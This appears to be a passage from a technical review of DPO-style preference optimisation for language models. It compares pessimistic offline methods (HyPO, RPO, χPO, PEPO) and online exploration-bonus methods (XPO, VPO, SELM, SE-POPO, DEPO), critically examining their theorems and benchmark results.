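DPO trains the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to be accurate on the responses in the data. Song and colleagues showed that this guarantees little about other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data come from a reference policy that only produces the first two. Lowering the best KL-regularised policy's implicit reward by 0.01 for both of them doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between their rewards. But at $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which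 never appears in the data. At $\beta=0.01$, 63% goes there.

Real language models give every response some probability, so no response is completely uncovered, but the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can still be enormous. Song and colleagues proved an upper bound for DPO that is proportional to the largest such ratio over all policies and responses. The standard pipeline does better because developers can clip the reward model's scores. If the scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy stays within a KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ of the reference policy.

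Song and colleagues added a similar safeguard to DPO. Their algorithm, HyPO, samples unlabelled responses from the current policy during training and uses them to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 46.4% against DPO's 42.2% with a 1.4B model, and 50.5% against 44.4% with a 2.8B model, averaged over three seeds. The KL divergence also fell by 30–40%. HyPO still trailed published results for PPO, and its guarantee requires coverage of every policy near the reference. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee.

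### Deriving a supervised loss from an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, get a single-policy guarantee by scoring each policy with an unfavourable reward function. Pessimistic MLE looks for the worst reward inside a confidence set. Here an adversary may pick any reward in the class, but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

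Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood, and $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength. The formula subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

This looks hard to optimise, but it reduces to a simple loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary moves first.
2. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the reweighted reference policy $\pi_r$, and its reward minus the KL penalty averages $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves
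$$\min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] \Big\}.$$
3. Substitute $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, as in the derivation of DPO. The likelihood becomes the DPO loss, and $\log Z_r$ cancels from the other term.
4. Drop $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$ from that term, since it doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

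The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for supervised training on example answers. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline, so their algorithm, RPO (regularised preference optimisation), combines DPO with training to imitate those responses.

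Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which response A beat response B, and a third response C never appears. Any policy that never answers B minimises the DPO loss, as long as it sometimes answers A, so such a policy could answer C half the time. The extra supervised term removes this freedom by pushing the probability of A to 1. Changing $\beta$ in DPO can't do this, because $\beta$ only changes how strongly each comparison pulls on the policy, not the direction of the pull.

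The swap in step 1 is the weak point. It holds if, roughly, the average of any two candidate reward functions is also a candidate. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but the rewards that a fixed-size neural network can express generally don't.

### What the supervised loss adds in practice

Liu and colleagues followed two training recipes from Zephyr, a series of openly released 7B chat models. One starts from a version of Mistral and uses UltraFeedback, and the other starts from a version of Gemma and uses a smaller mixture of preference data. The table below includes MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

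| Model and test | Starting model | Released Zephyr (DPO) | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.19% | 13.20% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.69% | 10.99% | 17.27% | 21.01% |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.20 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.35% | 14.78% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.61% | 12.14% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
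| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO is ahead of DPO in every row, but mostly by small margins. Its largest length-controlled lead is 2.1 points, while the two DPO versions of the Mistral model, trained with nearly the same recipe, differ by 8 points. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts for each model, GPT-4 gave RPO win rates of 56% and 54% over DPO, with standard errors of about 4 points.

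RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training than DPO, under which that probability fell steadily. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign of less over-optimisation, but it is weak evidence because RPO's added term raises that probability whether or not the policy's own answers improve.

The experiments also used different settings from those in the theorem. The theorem requires $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ (about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons) and a value of $\eta$ that depends on the complexity of the reward class. The experiments took $\beta$ from the DPO recipe and used $\eta=0.005$, which was chosen on held-out prompts.

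*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the same term with corrections for wrong labels and for length. It gives each comparison its own noise variable and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of noise. In effect, when a label strongly contradicts the model, the loss gradient with respect to the reward margin is at most $\lambda$ in size, compared with up to 1 under the ordinary loss. The paper's error bound for corrupted labels matches the best earlier rates for clean ones.

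### Changing the link function

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues leave the likelihood alone and change how the policy encodes a reward. Let $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation or χPO, uses

$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and otherwise keeps the DPO loss, apart from clipping very large differences in implicit reward.

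The extra $z$ matters when training would make a response much more likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the data suggest that one response has a reward 1 higher than another whose probability hasn't changed from the reference policy. DPO makes the better response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. χPO needs $z+\log z=11$, which gives a factor of only 8.8, so a rare response that looks good by luck stays fairly rare under χPO.

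The new link comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,(C^\pi-1).$$

If the reference policy generated the data, the χ² penalty is the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ in another form. The KL divergence can stay small even when coverage is very poor. For example, if a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 10%, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but $C^\pi$ is about 10,000.

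The proof uses this directly. If the implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, its average error on a policy's responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Leaving out constants, the most by which the penalised objective can overrate a policy is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however large $C^\pi$ is. The coverage of the trained policy drops out, and the final bound contains only the coverage of the good policy it competes with. The KL penalty does no work in this argument. It is there because a χ² penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the substitution that turns a reward into a policy.

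A small example with one prompt and 10,000 comparisons shows the difference between DPO and χPO. The reference policy answers A half the time, B and C once in 20,000 times each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has 0. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but which is which is unknown. About 14% of the time, neither B nor C appears in the data, so both possibilities have the same likelihood. Suppose the fit then picks the wrong one. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO gives the bad response almost always and loses 0.5 in reward compared with always answering A. χPO gives that response 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001.

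A better $\beta$ mostly fixes DPO here, since at $\beta = 0.11$ it loses only about 0.01. Huang and colleagues also built a harder example in which no value of $\beta$ works. RPO fails even on the small example, because its supervised term treats B and C alike and so can't break the tie, and the class doesn't contain a more cautious reward function. If the average of the two rewards were also a candidate, the adversary could choose it. This is why RPO's guarantee, unlike χPO's, needs the convexity condition.

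### χPO under long training and weak regularisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1B model and three seeds. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
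| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform equally well at the usual setting for DPO, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one epoch. Longer training and a small $\beta$ harm χPO much less than DPO, as the theory predicts, although χPO still lost 8 points by the fourth epoch at the larger $\beta$. The rows with $\beta=0.005$ exaggerate its advantage, because χPO adds a second penalty with the same weight and so regularises more at any given $\beta$. A developer who tunes DPO would not use 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but no evidence that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

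χPO's own $\beta$ still needs tuning. The best value in the theorem depends on the coverage of the best policy, which is unknown, and without it the bound grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ in place of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$.

### When another model wrote the data

The argument for χPO treats a large $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a sign that the data contain little information about a response. This holds only if the responses in the data came from the reference policy. UltraFeedback violates this assumption because its responses came from a pool of outside models.

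Barla and colleagues show how χPO can fail in a bandit with three responses. The best response makes up 93% of the data, so its reward is easy to estimate. When the reference policy has the same distribution as the data, χPO beats DPO. But when the reference policy gives 99.95% of its probability to a bad response and 0.025% to the best one, χPO treats the best response as uncertain and fails to choose it. This mismatch between the data and the reference policy is extreme, but the direction of the error is worrying because developers often use data from stronger models to get good answers that their own model rarely writes.

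Barla and colleagues say that RPO loses its guarantee on UltraFeedback too, but this seems too strict. RPO's supervised term needs samples from the baseline distribution, not their probabilities, and the preferred responses are such samples. They make up half of all responses in the data, so no response can be more than twice as common among them as in the data overall. Convexity is probably the bigger obstacle to applying RPO's theorem.

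### PEPO: an ensemble combined by its minimum

To avoid relying on the reference policy as a guide to coverage, Barla and colleagues use disagreement between policies trained on different data. Their algorithm is PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation). It splits the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains one policy $\pi_\ell$ on each, with a slightly altered DPO loss:

$$-\sum_{i\in\text{part }\ell}\log\sigma\big(m_i+\lambda_i\big),$$

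where $m_i$ is the margin by which the implicit reward favours the preferred response. The positive shift $\lambda_i$ lets the policy reach a given loss with a smaller margin. The combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\; e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x),$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale.

Suppose two members with equal offsets assign three responses the probabilities (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). Averaging them gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Taking the minimum for each response gives (0.60, 0.05, 0.05), which becomes about (0.86, 0.07, 0.07) after rescaling to sum to 1. The combined policy thus favours the response on which both members agree.

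Nobody can compute the rescaling for whole texts, but rejection sampling makes it unnecessary. One member proposes a response, and the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any member gives that response divided by the proposing member's value. The more the members disagree, the more attempts this takes.

For language models, Barla and colleagues changed nearly every part of the algorithm that the proof covers.

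| Part | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A table with an entry for every prompt and response | Low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights on a shared frozen network |
| Shift $\lambda$ | Depends on how often each pair appears and who wins | 0.1 for every pair |
| Ensemble size $L$ | $\tfrac72\log(\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/\delta)$, rounded up | 2, 3 or 4 |
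| Combination | Minimum over whole responses | Minimum at each token |

Here $\lvert\mathcal X\rvert$ and $\lvert\mathcal A\rvert$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. With 60,000 prompts, $10^{500}$ responses and $\delta=5\%$, the theorem requires about 8,100 policies, each trained on seven or eight comparisons.

The theorem's shift in effect adds two losses to a response's record. A response with three wins in four comparisons gets an implicit lead of 0, where maximum likelihood gives 1.10, while one with 300 wins in 400 barely changes. The version of UltraFeedback used here has one comparison per prompt, so every winner has a perfect record and the formula gives an infinite shift. Barla and colleagues tried several constant shifts and saw no substantial difference.

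Combining the policies token by token is more cautious than the original rule, because a product of minimums is never larger than the minimum of the products. It is also much faster, taking about 1.25 hours on one GPU to answer the AlpacaEval prompts, compared with about 80 hours for the original rule, which accepted almost no responses as training went on. The supporting lemma still involves only single-policy coverage, but it doesn't quantify the token-level estimation error.

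### Results on UltraFeedback

The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the initial model, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. Barla and colleagues report each method at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

PEPO scores 5.4 and 4.4 points higher than χPO. Each gap is about two and a half standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. The standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, because all runs used a single seed.

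The right-hand column shows results for a variant of RPO. Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss on the preferred responses, but Barla and colleagues apply it to the rejected ones as well, to approximate the whole data distribution. This may explain part of the variant's poor result on Mistral.

The training curves show the pattern that pessimism should produce. DPO's win rate rises for the first few epochs and then drops sharply, while PEPO's rises and levels off if the ensemble is large enough. That takes three members for Llama and two for Mistral and Zephyr. For Mistral and Zephyr, adding more members lowers the win rate because each trains on less data. In a simulated problem with 20 responses, PEPO found the best response with every ensemble size tried, and fastest with three members. Barla and colleagues also ran PEPO on Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, and describe its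 performance as convincing.

### Pessimism, ensembling or the choice of epoch

PEPO differs from DPO both in using several policies and in combining them pessimistically, and the results don't show how much each contributes. The most informative evidence comes from another combination rule, which takes the members' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In theory the multiple should be $\sqrt{L-1}$, or 1.4 with three members, but Barla and colleagues found that 0.1 worked better. With rejection sampling, this version had a higher win rate than the token-level minimum. A multiple of 0.1 makes the rule close to a plain average. Together with the finding that the shift hardly matters, this suggests that much of the gain comes from ensembling, as it did for reward models in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Barla and colleagues don't report results for a plain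 average of the same members, which would test this directly.

The curves may also be flat partly because each policy was trained less. Every run used batches of 64, so each policy in a three-member ensemble gets a third as many updates per epoch as DPO. A larger ensemble therefore delays over-optimisation even if taking the minimum has no effect.

Reporting only the best epoch hides PEPO's advantage of not declining in later epochs, but it may also inflate PEPO's score. A flat curve has several epochs near its peak, so choosing the best one on the test prompts is more likely to select a score that is high by chance. PEPO could also gain from the choice among three ensemble sizes, while the listed settings for the other two methods are fixed.

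Barla and colleagues argue that developers can't just stop DPO at its peak, because choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss gives the wrong one. In their runs, checkpoints with higher loss often had better win rates. But a developer can have a judge compare responses from each checkpoint on separate prompts, which is how they drew their curves. For the 8B model, this took about half an hour per checkpoint on a recent GPU. PEPO's practical advantage therefore depends on how far it beats DPO at DPO's best epoch, but the table of best-epoch results leaves out DPO.

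## Exploration bonuses in online preference optimisation

Pessimism suits a fixed data set, where nobody can find out whether an uncertain response is good. In online RLHF, the model can generate that response and a labeller can judge it, so many algorithms instead use optimism, which adds a bonus for moving away from familiar responses.

### What sampling from the current policy can miss

Online DPO explores only by chance, because its new comparisons use responses sampled from the current policy. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 samples on average to appear, or 5,000 rounds of two responses each. After 5,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that it hasn't appeared.

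Xie and colleagues built an example in which training can fail to make a good response more likely before it is first sampled. A prompt has two responses, a common one with a reward of 0.5 and a rare one with a reward of 1. Until the rare response is sampled, every comparison is between the common response and itself. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so training can leave the starting policy unchanged. The rare response has a probability of $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is 1 in 10,000 when $\beta$ is about 0.0136, so the expected number of samples needed to see it grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. The standard pipeline with PPO fails here for the same reason.

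Exploration is easier with real text than in this example. Good and mediocre answers share words and structure, so comparisons between common answers can also raise the probability of rare good ones. A rare type of answer also has many chances to appear. Xie and colleagues' own experiment used 20,000 prompts per round with two responses each, so an answer style with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt would appear about four times per round. How much online DPO needs an exploration bonus therefore depends on how well the model generalises, and some theorems for online RLHF hold without one.

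### A DPO loss plus a bonus

The algorithms below all choose the next policy by solving a version of

$$\min_\pi \big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\, B(\pi) \big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss summed over the comparisons so far, $B$ is the bonus and $\alpha$ is its weight. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives online DPO. (Similar bonuses exist for algorithms that treat preferences as a game.)

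The first bonuses came from an optimistic way of fitting the reward:

$$\max_r \Big\{ -\ell(r) + \alpha \max_\pi J_\beta(r,\pi) \Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood and $J_\beta(r,\pi)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$ minus the KL penalty. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the objective picks one under which the best policy would score highly. The policy does well if that reward function is right, and otherwise the next labels will provide evidence against it. RPO's adversary is the same construction with the opposite sign.

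Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, turned this into a loss on the policy. Comparisons can't determine the average reward for a prompt, so one can fix it at zero for the responses of some chosen policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Substituting the policy for the reward, as in DPO, then gives

$$\max_\pi J_\beta(r,\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

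The bonus therefore rises when the policy gives less probability to the responses of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, so optimism trains the policy to avoid the baseline responses that RPO would train it to imitate.

This solves the two-response example quickly. After one comparison of the common response with itself, the DPO loss is still flat, but the bonus favours moving probability to the rare response, and the policy samples it in the next round. But the bonus pushes the policy away from familiar responses without any information about which unfamiliar ones are good. With a million unseen responses, most attempts would be wasted unless the comparisons or the policy class ruled most of them out.

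### XPO

In XPO, one response in each comparison comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. The bonus is

$$B(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

With the right $\alpha$, Xie and colleagues proved that the best policy found in $T$ rounds satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

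The bound depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class, whereas earlier bounds used the coverage of the reference policy. In the two-response example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, but the rare response is up to 10,000 times as likely under a good policy as under the reference policy. The bound also has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is unavoidable for online DPO.

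Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with a simulated labeller. XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for online DPO (the same loop with $\alpha=0$). On GSM8K, XPO scored 76.0%, the starting model 73.5% and online DPO 72.9%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the leads on the two chat benchmarks are small, and caution that a different random seed can change either win rate by 3 to 4 points.

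The same tests included a published model trained with a simpler recipe, which has no bonus and compares the best and worst of eight sampled responses. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than XPO, and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, lower than XPO. The simpler recipe generates four times as many responses, but it is a serious competitor where labels cost much more than generating text.

### VPO and SELM

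VPO, the algorithm of Cen and colleagues, uses the bonus derived above with any fixed $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. For linear rewards, they proved a regret bound of order

$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa d T},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C$ limits the length of the weight vector and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio $\pi_{\text{cal}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $\sqrt T$ matches standard results for problems with directly observed rewards. The exponential factor is less satisfactory. At $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is about 160,000, and it grows with $1/\beta$ much as the waiting time of online DPO does, so the theorem gives little assurance when $\beta$ is small.

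In simulated bandits with 10 and 50 responses, VPO had slightly more regret than maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and less later, provided $\alpha$ was well chosen. On summaries of Reddit posts, with one small language model as the policy and another as the labeller, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. Reversing the sign of the exploration bonus turns the same loss into a pessimistic offline method. On a set of science questions, this version's accuracy held steady in long training while DPO's fell.

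Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrived at nearly the same bonus. Their algorithm, SELM, uses

$$B(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

and resets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the latest model after every round. Using Xie and colleagues' proof technique, they bounded the regret by a constant times

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{PGEC}}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

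Here $d_{\text{PGEC}}$ measures how often new comparisons can contradict a reward function that fits the old ones, and for log-linear policies it is roughly the number of features. The proof covers a variant of the algorithm that is closer to XPO than to the code. In the code, the model generates one new response per prompt, and a small ranking model picks the best and worst from the new response and the two already in UltraFeedback.

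SELM was compared with one of the better baselines in this literature. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for online DPO, then reused those settings for SELM. After three rounds starting from a Zephyr model, SELM scored 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 22.2%. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they scored 34.7% and 33.2%. SELM's lead on Llama shrinks to 0.8 points if online DPO is stopped after its second round, when it scored highest. SELM behaved like online DPO when $\alpha$ was very small and was less effective when $\alpha$ was large.

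Cen and colleagues later ran VPO on the same Zephyr model with SELM's best settings and compared it with the published DPO scores. VPO finished at 22.15%, almost the same as online DPO's 22.19%. VPO's loss is so similar to SELM's that this was close to a replication of SELM, but it didn't reproduce SELM's two-point lead. VPO's two win rates after the second round, 21.84% and 18.78%, are identical to SELM's, which may be a copying error.

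### SE-POPO and the reward range

All of these guarantees grow exponentially with either the reward range or a bound on the weights. Chen and colleagues removed this dependence by basing the bonus on win probability. SE-POPO pairs each response from the current policy with one from a second policy, the sampler $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. Its bonus is the policy's own predicted win rate against the sampler:

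$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The proof works as follows:

1. With a fixed sampler, the total shortfall in win probability over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{dT}$. Labels reveal win probabilities directly, so this step never divides by the slope of the logistic function.
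2. A shortfall in win probability converts into a shortfall in reward with a factor of at most $20R_{\max}$, as long as the policy's response is no more than 1 better than the sampler's.
3. A weak sampler violates that condition, but it is also easy to beat. Training against it yields a policy that is better by a constant amount, and this policy becomes the next sampler. After about $R_{\max}$ such intervals, the sampler is good enough for the second step.

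The result is a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. At $R_{\max}=5$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, whereas the corresponding factor for XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, is 485 million. The requirement is still enormous. For a gap of 0.1 it comes to 7.8 million comparisons before multiplying by $d$ and the logarithm. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

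Chen and colleagues tested the idea behind the changing sampler using online DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both training responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% of the time when the second always came from the starting model. They also report a substantial gap in average reward. These results support their argument that the policy learns little from easy comparisons, but ordinary online DPO already draws both responses from the current policy.

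### DEPO and a measured uncertainty

None of these bonuses estimates how uncertain a particular response is. DEPO, the algorithm in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does so with the elliptical formula from pessimistic MLE, now as a bonus instead of a penalty. Let $\psi$ be the difference between the features of two responses. The confidence radius is

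$$b_t(x,y,y')=w_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

with a width $w_t$ that the theorem prescribes. DEPO adds it inside SE-POPO's bonus:

$$B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b_t(x,y,y')\right)\right].$$

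The features come from a frozen copy of the starting model. The code averages its last-layer vectors over the tokens of a response and projects the result onto 512 random directions. Because this copy never changes, the features stay fixed during training, as the theory requires. (Other algorithms use similar radii to choose which pairs to label.)

The theorem bounds the total shortfall in win probability by

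$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt T\log\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}+e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big)\right).$$

$S$ limits the length of the weight vector, so an exponential factor has returned. The number $\gamma$ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the feature space. Under the theorem's assumptions, the new bound can improve on the worst case only in logarithmic factors, although the paper presents it as tighter. The second term in the worst case is $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$. Feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squared length, summed over $d$ directions, is at most 1. The least-covered direction therefore gets at most $1/d$, which means $\gamma\le 1/d$ and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}\ge d\sqrt T$.

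### A common comparison on Llama-3-8B

The DEPO paper compares four of these methods using the same Llama-3-8B model, prompts and simulated labeller. The table gives scores after three rounds and lists SE-POPO as POPO, the name of its inner loop, which runs with one fixed sampler. The two middle columns use the training labeller as the judge, with held-out training prompts in the first and AlpacaEval prompts in the second. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

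| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, training labeller | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.22% | – | – | 62.61% |
| Online DPO | 36.14% | 72.5% | 91.2% | 63.08% |
| XPO | 38.23% | 72.9% | 91.6% | 63.12% |
| SE-POPO | 40.13% | 73.2% | 92.4% | 63.18% |
| DEPO | 41.56% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 63.23% |

DEPO gains 31.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, but plain online DPO already gains 25.9, so the exploration bonus adds at most 5.4 points. That is still useful if it is real, and it is larger than the sampling error from the choice of prompts. The 1.4-point difference between DEPO and SE-POPO is within that error. On MMLU, the four trained models score within 0.15 points of one another.

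With the training labeller as judge, the leads are much smaller. DEPO beats online DPO by 1.6 points in both columns, and SE-POPO beats it by about 1 point. Chen and colleagues argue that this test is more relevant, and AlpacaEval 2 much less informative, because the people who label the data will usually also judge the deployed model. In their own experiments, SE-POPO slightly outscored Llama-3-405B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, although the Llama model has fifty times as many parameters, which is another reason for caution about that benchmark.

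The theorems are about the number of labels, and the advantage they show over passive sampling is exponential. DEPO's measured lead over online DPO can also be expressed in labels. After two rounds, DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts is 68.9%. Online DPO's is 66.6% after two rounds and 72.5% after three, so by linear interpolation it needs about 2.4 rounds to match DEPO. DEPO therefore saves about a sixth of the labels on held-out prompts, and nearly a quarter on the AlpacaEval prompts.

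The DEPO paper also tests the methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. When two programs are compared, the one that passes more test cases is preferred. The table shows the share of held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Online DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
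| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| SE-POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

This evidence is valuable because no judge is involved. DEPO leads online DPO by 4 to 5 points on easy and medium problems but by only 1 point on hard ones, where exploration should matter most. The starting model scores lower on medium problems than on hard ones, which is strange, so its medium score may be wrong.

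### Who ran the baselines

Each new method's designers ran or collected the baseline results themselves. XPO has the closest thing to independent support. Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found XPO 2.1 points ahead of online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2.0 in the original study. They used a different simulated labeller, but chose XPO's $\alpha$ by its AlpacaEval score.

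DEPO's table most likely sets new DEPO runs beside Chen and colleagues' earlier results for the three older methods, so it probably isn't a second confirmation of XPO and SE-POPO. It lists twelve average rewards for the older methods after the first and second rounds, and all twelve match the earlier figures to two decimal places. Fresh training runs would almost never agree so closely.

### What the code changes

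The experiments replace parts of every algorithm that the proofs depend on.

| Algorithm | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | The second response comes from a fixed policy | Both responses come from the current policy |
| SELM | A variant close to XPO | New responses compete with stored ones from UltraFeedback |
| SE-POPO | The bonus uses fresh responses, and each sampler stays fixed for a long interval | The bonus uses stored responses, and the sampler is always the current policy |
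| DEPO | The bonus uses fresh responses and a confidence width from the proof | The bonus uses stored responses and a tuned scale |

It is surprising that XPO's experiments draw both responses from the current policy, because Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop the algorithm exploring when $\beta$ is small. All the theorems assume that the policy is updated after each comparison, while the experiments use three large batches. The weight $\alpha$ is also zero in the third round for XPO in both studies and for SE-POPO, so that round is ordinary DPO.

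Chen and colleagues dropped fresh responses because generating them during training was too slow. Reweighting stored responses to imitate fresh ones worked very badly. They therefore kept only the half of the bonus that depends on the sampler's response:
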